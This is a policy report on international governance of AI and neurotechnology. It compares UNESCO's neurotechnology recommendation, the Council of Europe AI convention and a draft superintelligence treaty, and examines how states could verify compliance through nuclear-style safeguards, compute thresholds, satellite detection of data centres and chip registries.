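The recommendation also covers eye movements, heart rate and other non-neural data when someone could use them to infer a mental state. That would plausibly cover the trucking firms that replaced headbands with cameras. But it relies on consent where the rule in the table has a flat prohibition. A mine could still collect fatigue scores from drivers who agreed. The recommendation opposes implicit coercion, but a driver who needs the job may not feel free to refuse. On enhancement, it mainly recommends that national laws do not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. The state that bans memory implants and the rival that subsidises them could probably both accept that.

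The guide lists what governments "shall" do, but the word does not create a duty here, even though lawyers normally use it to write treaty duties. The Sociable (2025) quoted a clause from the draft that negotiators approved in May 2025, under which states "should" advance the ethics of neurotechnology "according to their specific contexts".

Some duties surrounding the recommendation are binding because they come from UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty. Each member has to submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it, in this case by mid-November 2026. Each member also has to report on what it has done, at times the General Conference sets. A government can meet both requirements even if it reports that it has not implemented the recommendation.

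For the same reason, a government that dislikes part of the text can ignore it and has little need for a reservation, the formal statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty. The United States, home to many of the leading neurotechnology companies, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The January guide is a step towards implementation in the countries that remain, but it only proposes policies and does not show that any of them has changed its law.

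### A treaty that leaves most choices to its parties

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, creates legal duties. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights, protect their personal data, and have a process for assessing and reducing risks. It must also assess whether any uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium, but it judges for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

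The word "maintain" allows a party to rely on laws it already has, as the Council of Europe (2024) confirmed in an explanatory report on the convention. The Council also confirmed that the convention is not intended to create new human rights. A country with good laws could therefore comply fully without changing anything.

The convention doesn't apply to national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still covers those. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions exclude much of what a goal about superintelligence would be meant to address. A military programme would be exempt, and so might a company's most capable model while it remained in the laboratory.

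Private companies were a difficult subject in the negotiations. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, each party must "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. It can commit to applying the convention's principles to them, as Norway has, or to taking "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures, so a government could meet its binding duty by asking companies to sign a non-binding code. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted the treaty's unequal coverage of public and private actors.

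Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also set up independent oversight at home. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they negotiate or use another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court under the convention. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Only the EU, which is not a member state of the Council, had ratified it, in May 2026. Once the convention has the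 required ratifications, it takes at least three months to enter into force, so it could not do so before April 2027 even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026.

### A draft agreement with exact limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went to the other extreme. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and they wrote a full treaty text that no government has adopted. It rests on two compute thresholds:

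| Compute used to train a system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit a new training run of that size. People could keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute each year. States could change the thresholds later.

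Another limit would require anyone with a cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about two standard servers, to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. At the realistic speed of an H100, 16 of them would need about five years to perform the 10²⁴ operations needed to break the ban. But they could perform 10²² operations, enough to require approval, in under three weeks. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore do such training without seeking approval, and the chip limit alone would not reveal it.

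The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This prohibition is much less precise than a FLOP count. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a paper on more efficient training "advances towards superintelligence", so someone would have to rule on such cases.

Scher and colleagues would give the final say to an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, while a technical body coordinated the restrictions and the checks on them. They argue that this reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council could adapt the rules quickly. For a country such as Brazil, this would be strong delegation, since outsiders would decide what it may build. The United States and China, whose conduct matters most, would delegate far less, because they would have no independent judge. They would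 sit on the council that judged them, and each would rely heavily on its own intelligence about the other.

Here is where the four texts stand on the three properties:

| Text | What it asks, and of whom | Who reviews it | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Development Goals | All UN members to pursue 17 goals | Each government, voluntarily | Low | Mixed | Low |
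| UNESCO recommendation | UNESCO members to regulate neurotechnology and neural data | Governments report to UNESCO | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Council of Europe convention | Parties to keep AI consistent with human rights | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | High once in force | Low | Low |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Parties to stop large training runs and some research | A technical body and a council led by the US and China | High if adopted | High on compute, low on research | High for most states, low for the US and China |

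### How a treaty reaches a company

All four texts are addressed to governments, but companies build most AI systems and brain devices. A treaty usually reaches companies in stages. A government first signs the treaty, showing that it intends to join, but it is not yet committed to the main duties. It then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it. In some countries, courts can apply a treaty directly. More often, the legislature has to pass a statute specifying which companies must do what, and a regulator enforces it.

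When the EU ratified the AI convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private firms through its AI Act, a 2024 law that already allowed regulators to fine companies. European AI companies therefore probably gained no new duties in May 2026. The ratification may still have other effects, such as making it awkward for a later European government to repeal the Act, but that is a weaker effect than one would expect from a binding treaty.

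Each stage can fail. The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it. A government may ratify a treaty and then pass a weak statute. In a federal country, the power to legislate may belong to the states or provinces, and the convention lets a federal government limit its obligations for that reason. A company can also move abroad. If the draft superintelligence agreement bound only the United States and China, a developer could look for chips in a third country, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest competitor would catch up within a couple of years. For these reasons, they want almost every country to join.

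Soft law can also reach companies through national legislation. A parliament could copy UNESCO's provisions on workers' consent into its labour code, and its courts could then enforce them against a mining company even without a treaty. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity without waiting for an international text. For rules like these, a government's willingness to legislate matters more than the legal status of the document it copies.

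### Whether a binding agreement is always better

The main argument for a treaty is credibility. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, held that a state's promises are more believable when they are precise legal duties applied by a third party, because breaking them then has worse consequences for the state. This matters most when keeping a promise means giving up something valuable. A government that stops a large training run may lose a military advantage if its rival continues, so it will want more from the rival than a declaration of good intentions. Under a treaty, a state suspected of a violation also has to explain why its conduct was lawful, and can't simply answer that its interests have changed.

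Abbott and colleagues left open whether binding and non-binding texts lead to very different conduct when no strong third party is involved. But they observed that governments take great care over which kind they sign, which suggests that governments think the difference matters.

Abbott and Snidal also argued that states often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is easier to negotiate, takes away less of their freedom, and suits subjects where nobody yet knows the right rule. Neurotechnology is a good example of such a subject, because governments writing a treaty on workplace headbands today would have to guess what the devices will be able to detect in ten years.

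The two recent texts took about equally long to write, although people often say that soft law is quicker. UNESCO's members drafted and negotiated their recommendation between 2023 and 2025, or over six years counting the earlier work that Smedley (2025) includes. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee produced its final paper in December 2021, and governments adopted the convention in May 2024. The main difference is that UNESCO's recommendation took effect the day it was adopted or the day after, while the convention was still waiting for four ratifications more than two years after its adoption.

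Soft law also attracts more states. UNESCO has 194 members, while the convention has 21 signatories. However, the larger number somewhat overstates support for the recommendation. No government had to accept it individually, and France's medical research institute, Inserm (2026), lists 80 countries at the main negotiation in May 2025.

A treaty can be binding and still require very little. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and they have argued since 1970 about what that means. The AI convention obliges parties to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliable AI, which almost any government could probably claim to be doing.

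States can also start with a non-binding or general agreement and add stricter obligations later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted as a non-binding text in 1948, and a binding covenant followed in 1966. To protect the ozone layer, governments agreed on a binding but mostly general treaty in 1985, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set exact limits on particular chemicals. This approach looks sensible for neural data, because national legislatures can copy UNESCO's text and a country that acts first loses little.

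This path is riskier for superintelligence, because AI might advance further in two years than the negotiations do. If rivals can't agree on a full treaty in time, they may do better to give up legal obligation than precision. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a court enforce a limit on its AI programme, so a vague treaty would give each side little to hold the other to. A joint statement that named a FLOP limit would have no legal force, but both governments would at least know what counted as breaking it.

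## What it means to verify compliance

Even if the United States and China agreed on an exact FLOP limit, neither would know whether the other was keeping to it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies with a rule.

Verification is easy to confuse with transparency, monitoring and trust. A state is transparent when it publishes information or lets others see it, even if nobody checks it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, file reports on their laboratories. Guthrie (2025), who has covered the treaty's meetings since 2006, notes that these reports were not designed to assess compliance. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information, for instance by satellite or electricity meter. It becomes verification only when someone compares the results with a rule. Trust means relying on a state without checking whether it complies.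 Verification reduces the need for trust, although each side still has to trust the instruments and the people who operate them.

The draft superintelligence agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. To verify compliance, someone first has to turn the ban into a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "this data centre carried out no training run above 10²⁴ operations in March". A claim like "this data centre behaves responsibly" is too vague to test. The state then declares its data centres, their chips and their workloads. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can look for facts that contradict it, for example in power records, chip logs or interviews with staff.

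Somebody then has to judge the evidence, which is harder when a state withholds it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. The verdict also has to come early enough for other states to respond. Running at a realistic speed, 1,000 hidden H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 would take about three days. Monthly inspections would have little chance of catching the larger violation before the training finished.

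### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the most developed system for verifying compliance. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. The agency applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

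The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency's timeliness goal is the longest it wants a diversion of that much material to go undetected. The quantities below come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
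|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals differ because some materials need more work before they can go into a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the process. But it estimates that such a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so a check that met the one-month goal could still come too late.

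Inspectors look for missing material through accounting. If a plant starts the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 514 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The difference could come from theft or from measurement error, which is larger at larger plants. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses cameras and tamper-evident seals, which can show that nobody moved the material even when measurements are too imprecise to do so.

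Accounting covers only material that a state declares. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors with much wider powers discovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that it approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium. They now also look for signs that a state's declaration is incomplete, as well as confirming that it is correct. In about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force, but states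 can decline to sign one. Even good inspectors rely on tips, as when an opposition group exposed Iran's hidden sites in 2002.

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency gather the evidence, but a board of 35 states decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can report that country to the UN Security Council, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

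Nuclear safeguards are a good model for the technical parts of an AI agreement but a weaker political precedent. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers, and they choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion about them for 2024 covered only "selected facilities". The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have therefore never accepted for their own nuclear programmes the kind of checking that an AI agreement would require of them.

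### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. If they choose sites at random, the chance of visiting at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of declared sites, V is the number of violators, n is the number of inspections, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every inspected site turns out to be honest. With 1,000 sites, a 90% chance of visiting at least one violator requires this many inspections:

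| Violators | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 205 |
| 1 | 900 |

Random inspections are much better at revealing widespread cheating than at finding a single violation. This is a problem for agreements on AI, because one large data centre might be enough to train a forbidden system.

Each extra dollar spent on verification adds less certainty than the one before. With 10 violators, doubling the inspections from 205 to 410 raises the chance of catching at least one from 90% to 99.5%. Guthrie makes the same point about biological weapons, where doubling the spending on verification would not double confidence. The formula doesn't determine how much certainty is enough, so governments have to decide.

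The formula assumes that an inspection always detects a violation. If inspectors miss half of the violations at the sites they visit, they need about 410 inspections instead of 205 when there are 10 violators. With a single violator, even visiting all 1,000 sites gives a 50% chance of catching it. The formula also assumes that violators can neither predict where inspectors will go nor clean up before they arrive.

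Repeating the inspections raises the chance of detection, but slowly. If inspectors visit a new random sample of 205 sites every year, they need about ten years for a 90% chance of finding one persistent violator. A satellite image or a whistleblower could lead them to the right site much sooner, so real inspectorates don't rely on random sampling alone.

The most important assumption is that the violators are among the declared sites. If the only violator is a secret facility, inspecting all 1,000 declared sites will not reveal it. Iraq's enrichment programme was a violation of this kind, and a hidden data centre would be another.

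### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme, which the treaty's own procedures had not detected.

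Compliance is harder to verify for biology than for nuclear material. Guthrie explains that accounting works badly for living organisms because they reproduce and die, so there is no real equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium. A state could grow a dangerous stock from a single vial. The purpose of the work is also hard to see, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can make a weapon. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible.

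In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible measures for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, both on site and from a distance, and concluded that some of them would strengthen the treaty. Governments then spent years negotiating a binding protocol. In 2001 the United States refused to support the draft, partly because inspections might expose companies' proprietary information, and the talks collapsed.

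Members did not return to the subject in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure makes success look closer than it is, because the group works by consensus, and if it fails to agree on the whole text, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. Some of the hardest disputes also remain. One, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), is over when a state may refuse to export biological materials and technology. The United States has also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the text on verification.

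The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Even if everyone agrees, the treaty won't gain inspectors, because the main proposal on verification is to set up a further working group to examine possible measures. Guthrie expected that group's results to go to the following review conference, now due in 2032, and substantive negotiations to start only after that.

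In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". *A very thin gruel indeed*, The Trench's analysis of the proposal, found no official text of the speech. Russia called the idea "brilliant", but it seems to have stalled. Fluegel found no further action by early December 2025, and the CBW Events reports on the August 2026 session do not mention it.

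It would have faced serious difficulties anyway. Guthrie asked whether a shared system might leak classified information from its training data, and whether states would trust its conclusions if nobody could explain how it had reached them. AI could help inspectors collect and compare information, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests, but it can't create a verification system that states have not agreed to. The convention has no duty to submit declarations for checking, no right of access and no accepted judge.

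### Catching a violation from the air

Some violations leave evidence that other countries can collect at home. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required countries to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. The gas has no natural source and lasts for decades in the air, so scientists can track it from stations far from any factory.

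In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes higher than before, an increase of roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government inspected factories and cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

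The measurements probably deserve much of the credit, since emissions fell soon after scientists published them, though the ozone treaty also gave China reasons to cooperate. But the measurements traced the emissions only to a region, and other investigators had to find the companies. The first paper about the rise in emissions also came six years after it began. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but it would be far too long for a training run that lasts a month. A training run also gives off no distinctive gas, and from outside, the data center looks like any other building that uses a lot of electricity.

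### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that agreements are fairly easy to make when states can check each other from outside. China, for example, could not have stopped its neighbours from sampling their own air. But when states need to let inspectors in, the inspections may expose so much that the agreement becomes unsafe.

Their argument starts with a state that has promised not to arm and is tempted to cheat in secret. Leaving out the discount it places on future gains, the state will keep its promise if

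[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if others discover the cheating. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

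Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If each period of work on a weapon has a 20% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 88% of attempts. For a slower weapon, with a 10% chance, catching 33% is enough. Satellites that caught half of all attempts could therefore support a ban on the slower weapon but not on the faster one.

If satellites aren't good enough, the state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. In the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military value, some level of access would make an agreement possible however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. There is therefore a minimum level of access, below which the inspected state would cheat, and a maximum, above which the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher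 than the maximum, no agreement will work.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and American intelligence had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An AI treaty that treats a refusal as proof of cheating could repeat this mistake. A refusal can violate the duty to cooperate without showing that the state has broken the underlying ban.

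Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. These cases support the theory, but they don't establish how often it holds. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The races were therefore important, but fear of inspection didn't necessarily cause all of that arming.

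Compliance with an AI agreement looks hard to verify because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, not just how many there are. The chips hold what developers most want to protect, which is the code and the model's weights (its trained parameters). An inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, while one who saw a missile factory would still have to build a missile. A developer that publishes its weights has less to lose, but a government would be unlikely to publish the weights of a military system.

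The usual reply is that states can design checks that reveal less, as they have before. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower access and signed the treaty in 1987. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

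A device for verifying AI agreements might examine a record of a training run inside a sealed room and report only whether the run matched what the state had declared. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to check rules on models, data and code while keeping all three confidential, but many of the necessary devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready, though they depend on people being willing to talk. A neutral inspectorate could also help if it reported only whether a state was complying. The experience of inspections in Iraq suggests that rival states would try to infiltrate it, and a single spy might steal an entire AI model.

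The reply is therefore right in principle but unproven for AI. How much verification has to establish depends on the rule. To check a limit on operations, inspectors need to know how much computing took place and may never have to read the model's weights. A rule that every powerful model must pass a safety test is harder to verify, because someone has to run the model and confirm that it is the same one the developer later uses.

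## Finding the computer chips that an AI agreement covers

Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is, so most proposals for AI agreements start with hardware. Supporters argue that advanced AI needs many specialised chips, that only a few companies can make them, and that large collections are hard to hide. If so, states can count, locate and supervise the chips, roughly as the IAEA does with plutonium.

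*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart from training data, algorithms and finished models. Compute is detectable, because training needs buildings that use a lot of power; excludable, because governments can deny people access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because it can be measured in operations.

### How many chips a violation takes

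How many chips forbidden AI needs depends on what the agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development, four of which limit the number of operations used in training. The draft superintelligence agreement has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵. Aguirre chose 10²⁷, as did Miotti and colleagues in a separate proposal.

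The table shows how many H100 chips it would take to reach each limit in 90 days at a realistic speed. It assumes about 1 kilowatt of electricity per chip.

| Limit (operations) | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁷ | About 320,000 | 320 MW |

A training run that broke the highest limit would use as much electricity as roughly 250,000 American homes, while one that broke the lowest would need about 40 standard servers. So the claim that dangerous AI needs many chips is most reliable for agreements with high limits. A state that wants a large safety margin has to set a low limit and then look for much smaller violations.

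These figures cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse consumer graphics cards or consider whether someone could break an agreement using ordinary hardware.

### Who makes the chips

The claim that few companies can make the chips holds up better. Production has four main steps:

1. **Lithography.** A machine prints circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns.
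2. **Fabrication.** A factory, or "fab", builds up the processor layer by layer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors.
3. **Memory.** An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly enough. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it.
4. **Packaging.** A factory joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

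Monitors at a small number of plants could therefore record nearly every advanced AI chip before its first sale and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today could secretly build a plant for frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex.

China is the main difficulty. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, and estimates of the output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, but even the lower figure is hundreds of times the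 320 chips in the table. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028.

These factories aren't secret, so they don't make an agreement impossible. The United States and its allies can use the concentrated supply chain to keep chips from China without its consent, but to verify an agreement with China, they would need people inside Chinese fabs. China would presumably want people inside TSMC's plants in return. Only three of the eight proposals include inspections of fabs.

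### Three ways around the controls

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Their principle is that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. A violator could then misuse chips that inspectors are already watching, acquire new chips that never enter the system, or keep existing chips that it never declared. The eight proposals deal with these possibilities unevenly:

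| Problem | What would solve it | Kinds of measure proposed | A common measure, and how many proposals include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control | No supervised site breaks the rules | 15 | On-site inspectors (7 of 8) |
| Acquisition of new chips | Every new chip goes to a supervised site | 11 | A registry of chip locations (7 of 8) |
| Hidden existing chips | Inspectors find every undeclared site that could break the rules | 8 | Satellite surveillance (6 of 8) |

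The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measure for finding hidden chips. The proposals borrow from one another, and Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them, so the popularity of the other measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider escape from control a solvable problem. If inspectors can't tell what a supervised data centre is doing, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. This works only as long as whoever controls the switch is willing to use it. A government can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, and keep both the chips and the building. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they assess only technical feasibility and don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

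They also expect tracking to keep working for new chips, even if an agreement has to cover smaller and smaller clusters. Each chip has its own record, so the records stay accurate when the size limit is lowered. But theft becomes more useful, because a thief needs fewer chips to build a cluster that the agreement covers.

An agreement would probably lose control of hidden chips first. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, each site gives off weaker signals and more buildings could contain one. But if all new chips are tracked, inspectors only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began, and that stock would shrink as chips broke down. This is a strong reason to start recording chips early, since every year of untracked production adds to the stock that inspectors later have to find.

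### Which data centres inspectors could find

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, has tried to account for the world's frontier AI chips using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures:

| Frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 million |
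| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |

You can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, though Epoch looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work on ownership. If 1% of those ran together, they could exceed the draft agreement's limit in about three days.

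The other approach is to look for the buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size or larger are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what hotels and hospitals use, and at 100 there may be nothing distinctive to see.

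The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and a better program might find smaller sites, which intelligence agencies may already be able to do. The study shows that sites above 10 megawatts can be detected, but it doesn't establish how small a site must be to escape all detection.

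It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records narrow the search, but they help less with smaller sites because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The numbers are probably higher now. Inspectors looking for a single violator might be able to visit most of 1,000 buildings, but they could hardly visit most of 30,000.

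People may be a better source of information than images. Chips need workers to buy, install and maintain them, and any of those workers might talk. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). An international agreement could offer similar rewards and protect informants in countries where reporting a state project might count as treason. Small sites are again harder to find, because fewer people know about them.

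### Keeping a register of chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should mainly track chips rather than rely on discovering secret data centres. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain, while a data centre can be built almost anywhere.

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle registry. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity when it left the packaging plant. The owner would report where it was installed and update the record whenever it was sold, moved or scrapped. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the machines against the record. This is easier than nuclear accounting in one respect, because measurement error hardly matters. If inspectors expect 8,000 chips and count 7,990, they know that ten are missing. They would still need proof that chips reported as broken had been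 destroyed.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. This would require access to the sites, which governments may refuse for military ones.

A chip can also help to prove its own location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and returns the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

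d = 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 6 milliseconds. That chip is within 900 km of Singapore, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km, so the check can't rule out Hong Kong. A slow connection can also delay a reply, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. Verifiers therefore need servers close to where honest owners keep their chips.

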